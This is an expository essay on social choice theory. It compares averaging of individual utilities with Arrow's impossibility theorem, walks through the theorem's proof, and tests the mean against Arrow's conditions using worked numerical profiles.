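# Averaging individual utilities and Arrow's theorem: turning many people's evaluations into one

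## Two ways to combine evaluations: numbers into numbers, rankings into a ranking

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' opinions into a single group opinion. The setting almost always consists of some people and some alternatives (candidates for an office, public projects, distributions of income), and each person thinks some of the alternatives are better than others. Social choice theorists look for rules that turn these opinions into a group verdict, and they try to work out the arguments for and against each rule.

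A person can evaluate alternatives by giving each one a number, as a gymnastics judge does, or by ranking them from best to worst. A group can average its members' numbers to get one number for each alternative. It cannot average rankings without deciding what each place is worth, so a rule that combines rankings into a single ranking usually has to work in some other way. Around 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Whether his result applies to averaging depends on exactly what each kind of rule takes as input and what it produces.

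### People in rows, alternatives in columns

Suppose that three people evaluate three alternatives, A, B and C, with numbers between 0 and 1.

| Profile 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Person 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Each row lists one person's evaluations of all the alternatives and is called that person's *individual profile*. Each column lists everyone's evaluations of one alternative. A's column, (1, 0, 0.8), is the *utility vector* of A.

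The literature uses "utility vector" in two ways. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) uses it for one voter's row, while the *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) use it for a column, with one entry for each person. Some authors also swap the table's rows and columns, so it is safer to check what each entry stands for than to rely on the term.

### Numbers into numbers

*The Nature of Individual Choices* (Shabani, 2018), a note of a few pages, states the averaging operation compactly and begins with where the numbers come from. In Shabani's model, a person requires certain objectives and an alternative offers certain objectives. Counting the matches gives odd results. If one person wants only α and another wants α, β and γ, an alternative that offers all three scores 1 with the first person and 3 with the second, although both get everything they asked for. Shabani therefore divides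 by the number of objectives the person has, which brings both scores to 1, and then lets people give some objectives more weight than others. The result is always between 0 and 1 and represents the share of what a person wants that the alternative delivers. Shabani notes that other measures of utility would also work.

An *evaluation function* takes everyone's individual profiles and returns one list of numbers for the group, the *social profile*. Shabani's example is the mean social profile,

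**u** = (1/N) (**u**¹ + **u**² + … + **u**ᴺ),

where N is the number of people and **u**ⁿ is the row of person n. For Profile 1 this is the bottom line of the table, (0.60, 0.53, 0.43). Shabani sets the operation apart from Arrow's at once: a social welfare function returns a social order when given individual orders, and an evaluation function works on vectors of numbers.

Shabani writes the evaluation function as f: [0,1]ᴺ → [0,1], which takes N numbers and returns one. The full table has N numbers for every alternative, so the definition fits the formula for the mean only if the group applies f to one column at a time. For A, this gives f(1, 0, 0.8) = 0.6. This works for the mean because averaging the rows as lists gives the same result as averaging each column separately. But it restricts the rule to using only A's column for A's group number, so everyone could change their minds about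 C without changing A's number.

Not every rule from numbers to numbers behaves like that. A group might first stretch or shrink each row until the person's best alternative has 1 and the worst has 0, and only then take averages. d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, describe this procedure under the name of relative utilitarianism. It takes in all the individual profiles and can return a list for the group, yet A's number now depends on what each person thinks of the other alternatives. (In Profile 1 the stretching would change nothing, because every row already runs from 0 to 1.)

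The narrower, column-by-column rule is usually called a *collective utility function*. Besides the sum, the *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* list the smallest number in the column, the largest, and the product of all the numbers. In Profile 1, every column contains both a 0 and a 1, so each of these three rules gives A, B and C the same value.

A *weighted average* lets some people count for more than others. Each person i has a weight wᵢ of at least zero, the weights add up to 1, and the group's number for an alternative x is w₁u₁(x) + … + w_N u_N(x). Suppose person 2 in Profile 1 has a weight of one half and the others have a quarter each. Then A gets 0.45, B gets 0.65 and C gets 0.40, so B overtakes A. If one person has all the weight, the social profile is a copy of that person's row. Doubling a person's weight relative to everyone else's has the same effect on the order of the alternatives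 as doubling every number in that person's row, so the weights cannot be chosen independently of the scales.

### Rankings into a ranking, and Sen's rule in between

Arrow's object contains no numbers. According to Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 article with the first version of the theorem, a *social welfare function* is a rule that states a social ordering for each set of individual orderings, one ordering per person. In symbols,

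R = f(R₁, …, R_N).

An ordering must compare any two alternatives, though they may tie. It must also be consistent, meaning that an alternative x that ranks no lower than y must also rank no lower than anything y ties with or beats. Arrow requires both each person's ranking and the group's ranking to meet these conditions. The rule must also produce a group ranking for every set of rankings people might have, not just the ones they have today.

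The economist Abram Bergson introduced the name "social welfare function" in 1938, before Arrow used it, for a function that gives each state of society a number, its welfare. Arrow discusses how this differs from his own use and thinks the difference matters little, because knowing the order is enough to pick the best of whatever alternatives are available. Both senses are still in use. For Armstrong and Mattei, a social welfare function returns a number for an alternative, and the mean is one example. A reader used to that sense who hears that Arrow proved social welfare functions impossible will think he proved something about the mean, when his theorem is about functions of rankings.

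Between the two stands a third kind of rule, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970. A *social welfare functional* takes everyone's numbers, as an evaluation function does, but returns a ranking, as Arrow's function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* has the definition in this form, and so does recent work such as *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026). The best-known case places x at least as high as y whenever

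u₁(x) + … + u_N(x) ≥ u₁(y) + … + u_N(y).

d’Aspremont and Gevers call this pure utilitarianism. As long as the same people evaluate every alternative, it makes no difference to the ranking whether one compares sums or means.

| Rule | Goes in | Comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation function | Everyone's numbers | One number per alternative | The mean social profile |
| Social welfare functional (Sen) | Everyone's numbers | One ranking | Ranking by the sum |
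| Social welfare function (Arrow) | Everyone's rankings | One ranking | Ranking by points for first, second and third place |

Any of Arrow's rules can be treated as one of Sen's by reading each person's ranking off the numbers, ignoring the rest of the information in them, and applying the rule. But some of Sen's rules, such as ranking by the mean, can't be treated as one of Arrow's, and one more table is enough to show this.

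### The same rankings, a different average

| Profile 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Person 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Mean | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Person 1 still ranks the alternatives A, B, C, person 2 ranks them B, C, A, and person 3 ranks them C, A, B. Only the spacing has changed. Person 1 now likes B almost as much as A, person 2 likes C more than before, and person 3 now likes A very little. The mean orders the alternatives A, B, C in Profile 1 and B, C, A in Profile 2, so A falls from first to last.

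A social welfare function in Arrow's sense receives the same three rankings from both tables, so it must return the same ranking for both. The mean returns a different ranking for each, so no social welfare function agrees with it on both tables. The rankings alone provide little basis for ordering the alternatives here, since each alternative comes first once, second once and last once.

A group that has only the rankings must choose the same winner in both profiles. A gives the best sum in Profile 1 but only 1.1 out of a possible 1.9 in Profile 2. B gives 1.6 out of a possible 1.8 in Profile 1 and the best sum in Profile 2. C gives less than the best sum in both, with 1.3 in Profile 1 and 1.8 in Profile 2. Computer scientists study the loss from having only rankings as *distortion*. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) defines the distortion of a choice as its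 worst-case loss over all the tables of numbers, within some permitted class, that are consistent with the rankings. This measure assumes that the sums are meaningful, which Arrow doubted.

The group loses information a second time if it computes a social profile and then keeps only the order. In Profile 2, B leads C by about 0.03, while A trails C by about 0.23. Means of (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) would produce the same ranking, B, C, A. This is harmless for picking a winner from the three, as Arrow saw, but it matters when the group has to combine its result with anything else. Suppose a fourth person gives A, B and C the numbers 0, 0.3 and 0.5. Added to the sums of Profile 2, these make 1.1, 2.2 and 2.3, and C wins. If the first three people's means had been (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), the new sums would be 0.3, 3.0 and 1.1, and B would win easily. A group that had recorded only the ranking B, C, A could not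 tell whether B or C should now win.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

The two tables differ only in spacing, so they convey different information only if spacing means something. Numbers carry *ordinal* information when only their order matters. Person 1's row in Profile 1, (1, 0.6, 0), then conveys the same information as the squares of its entries, (1, 0.36, 0), or any other three numbers in the same order. Numbers carry *cardinal* information when the relative size of the gaps matters too. In (1, 0.6, 0), the step from C up to B is one and a half times the step from B up to A. Squaring the entries changes that ratio, but multiplying each by 20 and adding 10, which gives (30, 22, 10), preserves it. A positive affine transformation is a change of this second kind, in which every number is multiplied by the same positive number and then increased or decreased by the same constant, as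 in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The standard way to determine whether person 1's utility for B is 0.6 or 0.9 uses gambles. Person 1 chooses between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Person 1 takes the lottery if p is close to 1 and B if p is close to 0. At some probability in between, person 1 is indifferent, and that probability is the utility of B on a scale where A is 1 and C is 0. This probability is 0.6 in Profile 1 and 0.9 in Profile 2, so at p = 0.8 person 1 would take the lottery in Profile 1 but B in Profile 2. The two rows therefore describe people who behave differently even though they rank the three alternatives alike.

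Numbers obtained in this way are called *von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, or vNM utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among lotteries obey a few axioms of consistency, some utility function u represents them, meaning that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected value of u. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states that this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. The lotteries therefore fix the ratios between the gaps in one person's utilities, but not the zero or the unit. Since each lottery involves only one person, the choices of person 1 and person 2 don't show whether a step of 0.1 is as large for one as for the other.

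### Why Arrow left utilities out

Arrow had two reasons for working with rankings alone. The first concerns the rows. The 1950 article assumes that utility "is not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics". The second, better-known reason concerns the columns. In a passage from the 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), Arrow writes that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual", a magnitude in that person's mind, to the utility of another. This reason would stand even if vNM utilities measured each person's preferences perfectly. Adding up column B in Profile 1 means adding person 1's 0.6 to person 2's 1, which requires a common unit. If there is no fact about how strong one person's preference must be to make up for another person's opposite preference, the group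 can't use the spacing in each row and may as well ask for rankings.

But the conclusion is stricter than the reason requires. People can grade alternatives as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible". Someone who calls A good and B acceptable ranks them the same way as someone who calls A good and B terrible, but has told the group something different. Such grades need not show how large the gaps between alternatives are, and Arrow's argument against adding utilities is no reason to exclude them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Arrow's omission of them as an oversight.

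The strength of the argument against adding utilities depends on what the rule is used for. Election organisers can often get little more than a ranking from voters, and Armstrong and Mattei point out that voters may not know their exact utilities. The case is different for an official who has to compare two distributions of income. d'Aspremont and Gevers give the example of someone who holds that an extra pound does more for the poor than for the rich and that society should maximize the total benefit. Arrow's framework cannot represent this simple and familiar view, because individual rankings cannot express that one person gains more than another loses. Sen's functional can represent it, but the numbers it takes in must already be comparable, and somebody has to choose them beforehand. d'Aspremont and Gevers concede that two entirely rational observers may choose differently, and the theory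 of such functionals gives them little help in settling the disagreement.

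## What Arrow's theorem rules out, and why

Suppose the three people in Profile 1 submit only their rankings: A, B, C from person 1, B, C, A from person 2, and C, A, B from person 3. The most natural way to combine these into a group ranking is to take a majority vote on each pair of alternatives.

### A majority for every pair, and no ranking

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. A ranking would then have to put A above C. But persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A, and the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet published this observation in 1785, and social choice theorists call it Condorcet's paradox.

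A group whose preferences form a cycle has no best alternative. If it votes in stages, the order of the votes determines the outcome. When A meets B first and the winner meets C, C wins. When B meets C first, A wins, and when A meets C first, B wins. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore pick the winner. In the 1963 edition of his book, Arrow gave this as a reason for requiring a proper ranking, since a group that has one makes the same choice whatever the order of the votes.

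Cycles need not be common. With three people, three alternatives and no ties, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this share rises with the number of people and alternatives if every combination is equally likely, but that even small systematic departures from this assumption can make cycles much rarer. Arrow listed the conditions that a better method than majority voting would have to meet, and asked whether any method meets them.

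### The five conditions

The conditions have changed a little since 1951. In the form that is now standard, they require the following of a social welfare function:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule returns a result for every combination of individual orderings, including orderings with ties. Three alternatives allow 13 orderings, so three people can produce 13³ = 2,197 combinations.
- *Social ordering*: the result always compares every two alternatives and is always transitive, so it never contains a cycle.
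- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x strictly above y.
- *Ordinal independence*: if each person ranks x against y the same way in two combinations of rankings, the group also ranks x against y the same way in both. Arrow's name for this was the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, for every pair of alternatives and every combination of rankings.

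Arrow's theorem states that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people faces at least three alternatives. Majority voting meets all five when there are only two alternatives, but with three or more it fails only social ordering.

The word "dictator" is misleading because a person can meet the definition without having any influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that votes by majority, one of whose members, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest. Zelig is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator. Unrestricted domain removes such cases, because it includes combinations of preferences in which everyone else disagrees with the supposed dictator, and a dictator must prevail in those too.

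Ordinal independence looks like the most technical of the five conditions, and the theorem depends heavily on it. The obvious way to repair Condorcet's cycle is to declare a three-way tie. The table shows the rankings behind Profile 1 next to a second combination of rankings.

| | Rankings behind Profile 1 | Second combination |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Person 2 | B, C, A | B, A, C |
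| Person 3 | C, A, B | A, C, B |

Each person ranks A against B the same way in both columns, and likewise B against C. If the group declares a tie on the left, ordinal independence requires it to rank A level with B, and B level with C, on the right. A must then be level with C. But on the right all three people prefer A to C, so weak Pareto requires A to be above C. The group therefore cannot declare a tie on the left, however fair it looks. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves more generally that when there are at least three alternatives and no individual ranking contains a tie, a rule that meets weak Pareto and ordinal independence never returns a tie.

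### Power over one pair spreads to every pair

The standard proof examines which people can settle how the group ranks two options. A coalition is any set of people, from one person to everyone. It is *decisive* for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever all the coalition's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. It is *almost decisive* for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever all the coalition's members do and everyone else prefers y to x.

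*Arrow's impossibility result*, a textbook chapter, presents the proof in much the same form as Arrow and Sen did. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) uses the same two lemmas under the names "field expansion" and "group contraction". Field expansion shows that a coalition with power over one pair of alternatives has power over every pair.

Suppose that a coalition G is almost decisive for A over B. To show that it is decisive for A over C, take any combination of rankings in which all members of G prefer A to C. The other people may rank A and C however they like. Now move B and leave everything else alone. The members of G put B between A and C, and everybody else puts B above both. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule returns a result for these new rankings, and the other conditions determine part of it:

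1. The members of G prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. G is almost decisive for A over B, so A is above B.
2. Everyone prefers B to C, so by weak Pareto B is above C.
3. By social ordering, A is above C.
4. Nobody changed their ranking of A against C when B moved. By ordinal independence, A is also above C in the original combination.

The last step extends a result about some specially constructed rankings to the general case. G gets A ranked above C no matter how the others rank A and C, so G is decisive for that pair.

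A symmetric argument replaces the upper alternative instead of the lower one. Suppose the members of G prefer C to B, and that they move A between the two while everybody else moves A below both. Everyone now prefers C to A, and G secures A over B, so the collective ranking puts C above B.

These two replacements extend a coalition's decisiveness from any pair to any other. If the coalition is almost decisive for A over B, replacing the lower alternative makes it decisive for A over C. Replacing the upper alternative then gives B over C, replacing the lower gives B over A, and replacing the upper again gives C over A. Replacing the upper alternative in the original pair gives C over B, and replacing the lower one in A over C gives full decisiveness for A over B. The same replacements cover any further alternatives, so a coalition that is almost decisive for a single pair is decisive for all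 pairs. The argument requires at least three alternatives because each replacement brings in one from outside the pair.

### A decisive coalition shrinks until one person is left

Suppose now that G is decisive and has at least two members. Split it into two parts, G₁ and G₂, with at least one person in each. Since the rule accepts any rankings, give everyone one of the three rankings behind Condorcet's cycle:

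| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of G₁ | A, B, C |
| Members of G₂ | C, A, B |
| Everyone else | B, C, A |

Everyone in G prefers A to B, so the group ranking puts A above B. Social ordering requires the group ranking to compare B with C as well, so it either puts B at least as high as C or puts C above B.

Only the members of G₂ prefer C to B, so if C is above B in the social ranking, they have prevailed against everyone else. By ordinal independence, C is ranked above B whenever opinion on the two divides this way, so G₂ is almost decisive for C over B.

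If B is at least as high as C, then A must be above C, because A is above B. Only the members of G₁ prefer A to C, so G₁ is almost decisive for A over C.

In either case, one part of G is almost decisive for some pair, and that part is then decisive for every pair by field expansion. So any decisive coalition of two or more people contains a smaller one.

Weak Pareto makes the whole population decisive. We can split the population, keep a part that is decisive, and split that part again. Each split removes at least one person, so in a finite population the process ends with a single person who is decisive for every pair. That person is a dictator, which contradicts the fifth condition. In an infinite population, the splitting might never end, and some rules meet all five conditions. Gammie, in *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem*, wrote out Sen's version of the argument for a computer proof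 checker.

Majority voting avoids the argument's conclusion by violating social ordering. With three people, any two are decisive for every pair of alternatives, but no single person is. Let G be persons 1 and 3 in Profile 1. Majority voting ranks A above B and B above C, so social ordering would require A to be above C, which only person 1 prefers. Persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so majority voting ranks C above A, which creates a cycle. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) states the theorem as the claim that any rule meeting the other four conditions must return a cycle for some combination of rankings.

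Some of the links in such a cycle may be ties, so a milder way out is to require only strict preferences to be transitive. For example, the group could put x above y only when everyone agrees and call every other pair a tie. In the second combination from the earlier table, A would then be above C, and B would be tied with both. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, there must be a set of people who settle any question on which they all agree. Each of them can also prevent the group from strictly preferring an alternative that he or she ranks lower. If the set contains only one person, that person is a dictator, and if it contains everybody, as it does under the unanimity rule, most disputes end in a tie.

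The proof uses every condition, and dropping any one of them makes room for some rule, though often not an attractive one.

| Condition dropped | A rule that meets the other four |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting among an odd number of people, on suitably similar rankings |
| Social ordering | Majority voting on each pair |
| Weak Pareto | A fixed ranking that ignores everybody |
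| Ordinal independence | Ranking by points for first, second and third place |
| Non-dictatorship | A copy of one person's ranking |

### What the theorem covers

Arrow's theorem covers every rule whose only input is a ranking from each person, including rules that use points, rounds of elimination or a formula nobody has thought of yet. Even if a committee chose a group ranking separately for each of the 2,197 combinations, the resulting table would still violate one of the conditions. Some combinations cause no trouble, such as those in which all three people rank A, B and C alike.

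Arrow's theorem does not apply to a judgment about one actual combination of rankings. Ordinal independence restricts how the results for two combinations can differ, so it has no effect when there is only one. Bergson and the economist Paul Samuelson thought of social welfare as a ranking of the alternatives for a single combination, that of people with the preferences they have. Ian Little, an early critic, objected in 1952 that if tastes changed we would have "a new world and a new order", and saw no reason why the new order should bear any particular relation to the old one.

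In 1976 Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved impossibility theorems for a single combination of rankings. They replaced independence with *neutrality*, which requires the group to treat two pairs of alternatives alike if people divide over them in the same way. This is hard to accept when the alternatives are distributions of wealth. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a rich Peter giving money to a poor Paul with a poor Peter giving money to a rich Paul. Paul favors the transfer and Peter opposes it in both cases, so neutrality requires the same verdict on both. Samuelson made a similar objection with an example about dividing 100 chocolates. I think the objection succeeds, so these theorems don't refute anyone who cares about who is rich.

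A group can also avoid Arrow's result if it knows in advance that its members' rankings will be similar enough. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the alternatives can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on either side. Tax rates are a typical example. With three alternatives, this means that nobody ranks the middle one last. In Profile 1 each alternative is ranked last by somebody, so the rankings aren't single-peaked on any line. If person 3 instead ranks the alternatives C, B, A, all three rankings are single-peaked on the line A, B, C. A majority then prefers B to both A and C, and C to A, so the majority ranking is B, C, A.

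Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always happens with an odd number of people. Majority voting returns an ordering, and its top alternative is the favourite of the median person, the one in the middle when people are arranged by where their favourites fall on the line. In the example this is person 2. With an even number of people, majority voting can fail to return an ordering. If one person ranks the alternatives C, A, B and another ranks them B, C, A, both rankings are single-peaked on the line B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, but both people prefer C to A. Adding an imaginary voter with a fixed ranking that is single-peaked on the same line solves this by making the number of voters odd.

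How often real opinions fit on a line is an empirical question. Some political scientists think discussion makes them more likely to fit, by getting people to agree on what a choice is about even when they disagree on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments with deliberative opinion polls that are consistent with this idea, but says the idea needs more testing.

Some restrictions on preferences don't prevent majority cycles. Suppose three people divide 100 coins, and each is known to care only about their own share. This excludes many rankings, but majority voting still produces a cycle: (0, 60, 40) beats (60, 40, 0), (40, 0, 60) beats (0, 60, 40), and (60, 40, 0) beats (40, 0, 60), each by two votes to one.

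Finally, the theorem doesn't cover rules that use more than rankings. Ranking alternatives by their median grade meets all five conditions, restated for grades, when the number of people is odd and at least three. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that this way of voting was "not included in my theorem". But it avoids the impossibility only if people use the grades in roughly the same way. If one person's "good" may be another's "terrible", the grades convey no more than rankings do, and a closely related impossibility result applies. Averaging also uses more than rankings, but Sen extended the framework to numbers, which makes it possible to ask what the conditions would require of averaging.

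### Should other alternatives count?

An election with several candidates and no common left-right line cannot avoid the theorem in any of these ways. In practice, such elections give up ordinal independence. Almost every familiar method for three or more candidates violates it, including ordinary plurality voting and the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. This is a defect only to the extent that there are good reasons for the condition, and Arrow's own reasons were not very good.

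Arrow's original condition differs from the one now in use, which is part of the difficulty. His condition concerns choices from a menu of available alternatives. If everyone ranks the alternatives on the menu the same way in two combinations of individual rankings, the group must choose the same from that menu in both. Under the pairwise version now in use, if everyone ranks two alternatives the same way in both combinations, the group must also rank them the same way in both. The two conditions are equivalent for Arrow because he assumes that the community, as he put it in 1950, orders the alternatives "once for all" and then takes the highest one available.

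Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, treat that assumption as a separate condition, menu independence, and credit Sen with pointing it out in 1993. Suppose a group uses a points system that counts only places among the alternatives on the menu. With the rankings of Profile 1, A, B and C tie when all three are available, but A wins when only A and B are. The rule meets Arrow's version because preferences about alternatives off the menu never affect the choice. But it has no single ranking for all menus, since A and B tie on one menu and A beats B on the other. Sen defends such behaviour with the example of a polite guest who may leave the last apple in a fruit basket but take one when there are two.

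Arrow's best-known argument for independence involves a change in the available candidates, whereas ordinal independence concerns changes in preferences while the two alternatives being compared stay the same. In 1951 he described a candidate who dies after the votes are in, and wrote that the group should surely cross out the dead candidate's name and consider only the order of the rest. Nobody's preferences change in this example, and a group that had already ranked all the candidates by points could simply take the next name on its list.

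In 1963 Arrow gave a different reason: social choice should rest on observable behaviour. Ideally, one could observe people's preferences among available alternatives, but not among unavailable ones. This is a fair reason to ignore what voters think of Abraham Lincoln when the candidates are living politicians, but it doesn't support the condition as Arrow needs it. The political theorist Gerry Mackie replied in 2003 that the argument switches between two meanings of "irrelevant". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the American election of 2000, where ordinal independence also forbids using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank George W. Bush against Al Gore. Nader was on the ballot, and preferences about him were as observable as any others. I find this reply decisive against the observability argument.

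A better defence of independence concerns strategic voting. If the ranking of two candidates depends on where voters place a third, a voter may gain by ranking the third insincerely. The political scientist Iain McLean warns that without independence "you have gross manipulability". Arrow did not rely on this argument when he presented the theorem, and the argument matters more for elections than for an official who already knows what people prefer.

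### Four children with one more toy, and a fifth who dies

Critics also argue that the excluded information is valuable. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines choosing between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer x and one prefers y, so x seems better. A messenger then adds that each of the four may choose 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness that will be treated under y, but under x she will die a long and terrifying death. Nobody's ranking has changed, but Pearce now wants y, as almost anyone would.

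Pearce accepts the objection that the messenger has described the alternatives rather than the children's preferences, and changes the story. Now the messenger reports only that four of the children barely care and want to go back to playing, while the fifth would fall into a crisis from which she would probably never recover. The rankings are the same as before, and they again omit what matters most, which is how strongly each child cares about the outcome.

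The example counts against relying on rankings alone, but it doesn't refute ordinal independence. It has only two alternatives, so the group has no third one to ignore and, as Pearce notes, the condition holds trivially.

Peitler and Schlag extend the example to make independence relevant. They add four conceivable but unavailable alternatives. In each, one of the first four children dies and every other child gets 1,001 toys. Compared with these alternatives, giving up a toy is a tiny loss to the first four children, while the fifth stands to lose almost everything. But this comparison depends on von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. If each child cares only about its own fate, none of the new alternatives falls between x and y in any child's ranking, so someone who had only the longer rankings would still not know whose loss was large.

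The judgment of Solomon, which Piotr Dworczak suggested to Pearce, is a cleaner case because it needs nothing but rankings. Two women claim a baby, and Solomon may give it to woman 1, give it to woman 2, or cut it in half. Each woman most wants the baby for herself. If woman 1 would rather see the baby go to her rival than have it killed, and woman 2 would rather have it killed, Solomon gives it to woman 1. If their second choices are the other way round, he gives it to woman 2. The women's preferences between the two awards are the same in both cases, so ordinal independence would require the same decision. What they think of the third alternative, which Solomon has no wish to carry out, tells him who the mother is. (The story assumes that the women answer honestly, or at least do not see through the test.)

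Pearce's general argument starts with an outside observer who cares about everyone, doesn't know how each person would experience each alternative, and has coherent beliefs about the possibilities. The observer learns everyone's ranking, updates those beliefs, and ranks the alternatives by expected value. This method works for every combination of rankings and always produces an ordering. If everyone prefers x to y, so does the observer. If the observer also treats people symmetrically, nobody is a dictator. Four of Arrow's five conditions therefore hold, so by his theorem the fifth, ordinal independence, must fail. Pearce concludes that a rational observer will violate ordinal independence, and that the theorem shows only that discarding useful information has bad results. The mathematician Donald Saari reached much the same interpretation of the theorem in 1995 without using an observer.

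The argument is valid, and it shows that violating independence is not irrational in itself. It is weaker when applied to voting, because Pearce's observer takes the rankings as honest, and honesty can't be assumed in an election. A defender of independence could also say that a voting rule should settle disagreements by a fixed procedure, without guessing what people feel.

Rankings give only weak evidence of how strongly people prefer one alternative to another, even to an official who is willing to guess. Someone who places ten alternatives between x and y may care more about the difference than someone who places none. But Sen cautions that many alternatives can fit into a small gap, and that a large gap may contain none.

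## Which of Arrow's conditions averaging meets

When a group averages, people supply numbers, so the group does not have to infer the strength of their preferences from rankings. Arrow's conditions are about rankings, so we have to restate them for tables of numbers before testing the mean against them. We will test the social welfare functional that ranks alternatives by m(x), the mean of the numbers people give to x.

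### Four conditions that the mean meets

- *Unrestricted domain* now requires a group ranking for every possible table of numbers. Any finite list of numbers has a mean, so there is always a result.
- *Social ordering* holds because means are numbers. Of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and if m(x) ≥ m(y) and m(y) ≥ m(z), then m(x) ≥ m(z). Pairwise majorities form a cycle in Profile 1, but the means 0.60, 0.53 and 0.43 cannot.
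- *Weak Pareto* requires x to be above y if everyone gives x a higher number than y. Adding up these N inequalities and dividing by N gives m(x) > m(y).
- *Non-dictatorship* requires that anyone can be overruled. Pick any person and suppose that he or she gives x 0.6 and y 0.5, while everybody else gives x 0 and y 1. The numbers for x add up to 0.6 and those for y to at least 1.5, so the group puts y above x.

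Non-dictatorship offers little protection once the weights are unequal. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and one person has nine tenths of the weight. If this person prefers x to y by 0.1 and everyone else prefers y by 1, y wins by 0.1 to 0.09, so this person is not a dictator. But this person still prevails whenever his or her preference for one alternative exceeds a ninth, whatever the others prefer.

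*Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) uses a stronger condition called *anonymity*, under which the group must treat two utility vectors as equally good if one is a rearrangement of the other, as (1, 0, 0.8) is of (0, 0.8, 1). The ordinary mean meets this condition, but a weighted average with unequal weights does not.

### Three versions of independence

Whether the mean meets the remaining condition, independence, depends on which of three versions one has in mind.

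The mean works *column by column*: the group's number for x depends only on the numbers that people give to x.

*Numerical independence* requires the group to rank alternatives x and y the same way in two tables if each person's numbers for x and y are the same in both. Any rule that works column by column meets this condition, because the columns for x and y determine the group's numbers for them, and therefore their order.

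The converse is false. Suppose a group divides each mean by the sum of the means, so that the results add up to 1. In Profile 1, A, B and C then get about 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. If people raise their numbers for C, A's share falls, so the rule does not work column by column. But B's share falls in the same proportion, so A stays ahead of B.

Giving points for places in each person's ranking violates even numerical independence. In an example from d'Aspremont and Gevers, two people give x the numbers (1, 2) and y the numbers (2, 1). If both put a third alternative z last, x and y tie on points. If the second person then moves z to 1.5, between y and x, y loses a point and x wins, although neither person has changed their numbers for x or y.

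Arrow's theorem uses *ordinal independence*, which is stricter. It applies even when people's numbers for x and y change, as long as each person still ranks x and y in the same order. The mean violates it, as comparing A and B in the two profiles shows.

| A's number minus B's | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Person 2 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Person 3 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Sum | +0.2 | −0.8 |

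Each person's sign is the same in both columns, but the sum changes sign. C has nothing to do with this.

Ordinal independence therefore combines two demands. The ranking of x against y must disregard the other alternatives, and it must disregard everything about people's numbers except their order. The mean meets only the first demand, which is all that numerical independence requires. As d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, numerical independence implies no invariance condition, whereas Arrow's version does.

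Even specialists' wording can blur the difference between the two versions of independence. In their introduction, Blackorby and Bossert explain independence in terms of how each person ranks the two alternatives, which is the ordinal version. Their formal definition uses the utility numbers, and adding utilities meets the condition only under that definition.

### Why this does not refute Arrow

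The mean meets four of Arrow's conditions and a numerical version of the fifth. This does not contradict his theorem, which covers only rules that work from rankings. One step of the proof fails under averaging. If a coalition gets its preferred ranking of two alternatives once, ordinal independence guarantees that it will do so whenever people divide over that pair in the same way. Averaging gives no such guarantee. Persons 1 and 3 get A ranked above B in Profile 1 but lose to person 2 in Profile 2, although each person ranks A and B the same way in both profiles.

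Averaging is therefore a way around the theorem for anyone who has suitable utility numbers. But someone who agrees with Arrow that adding different people's utilities makes no sense will think averaging meets these conditions only because it uses meaningless information.

### Keeney's five conditions for utilities

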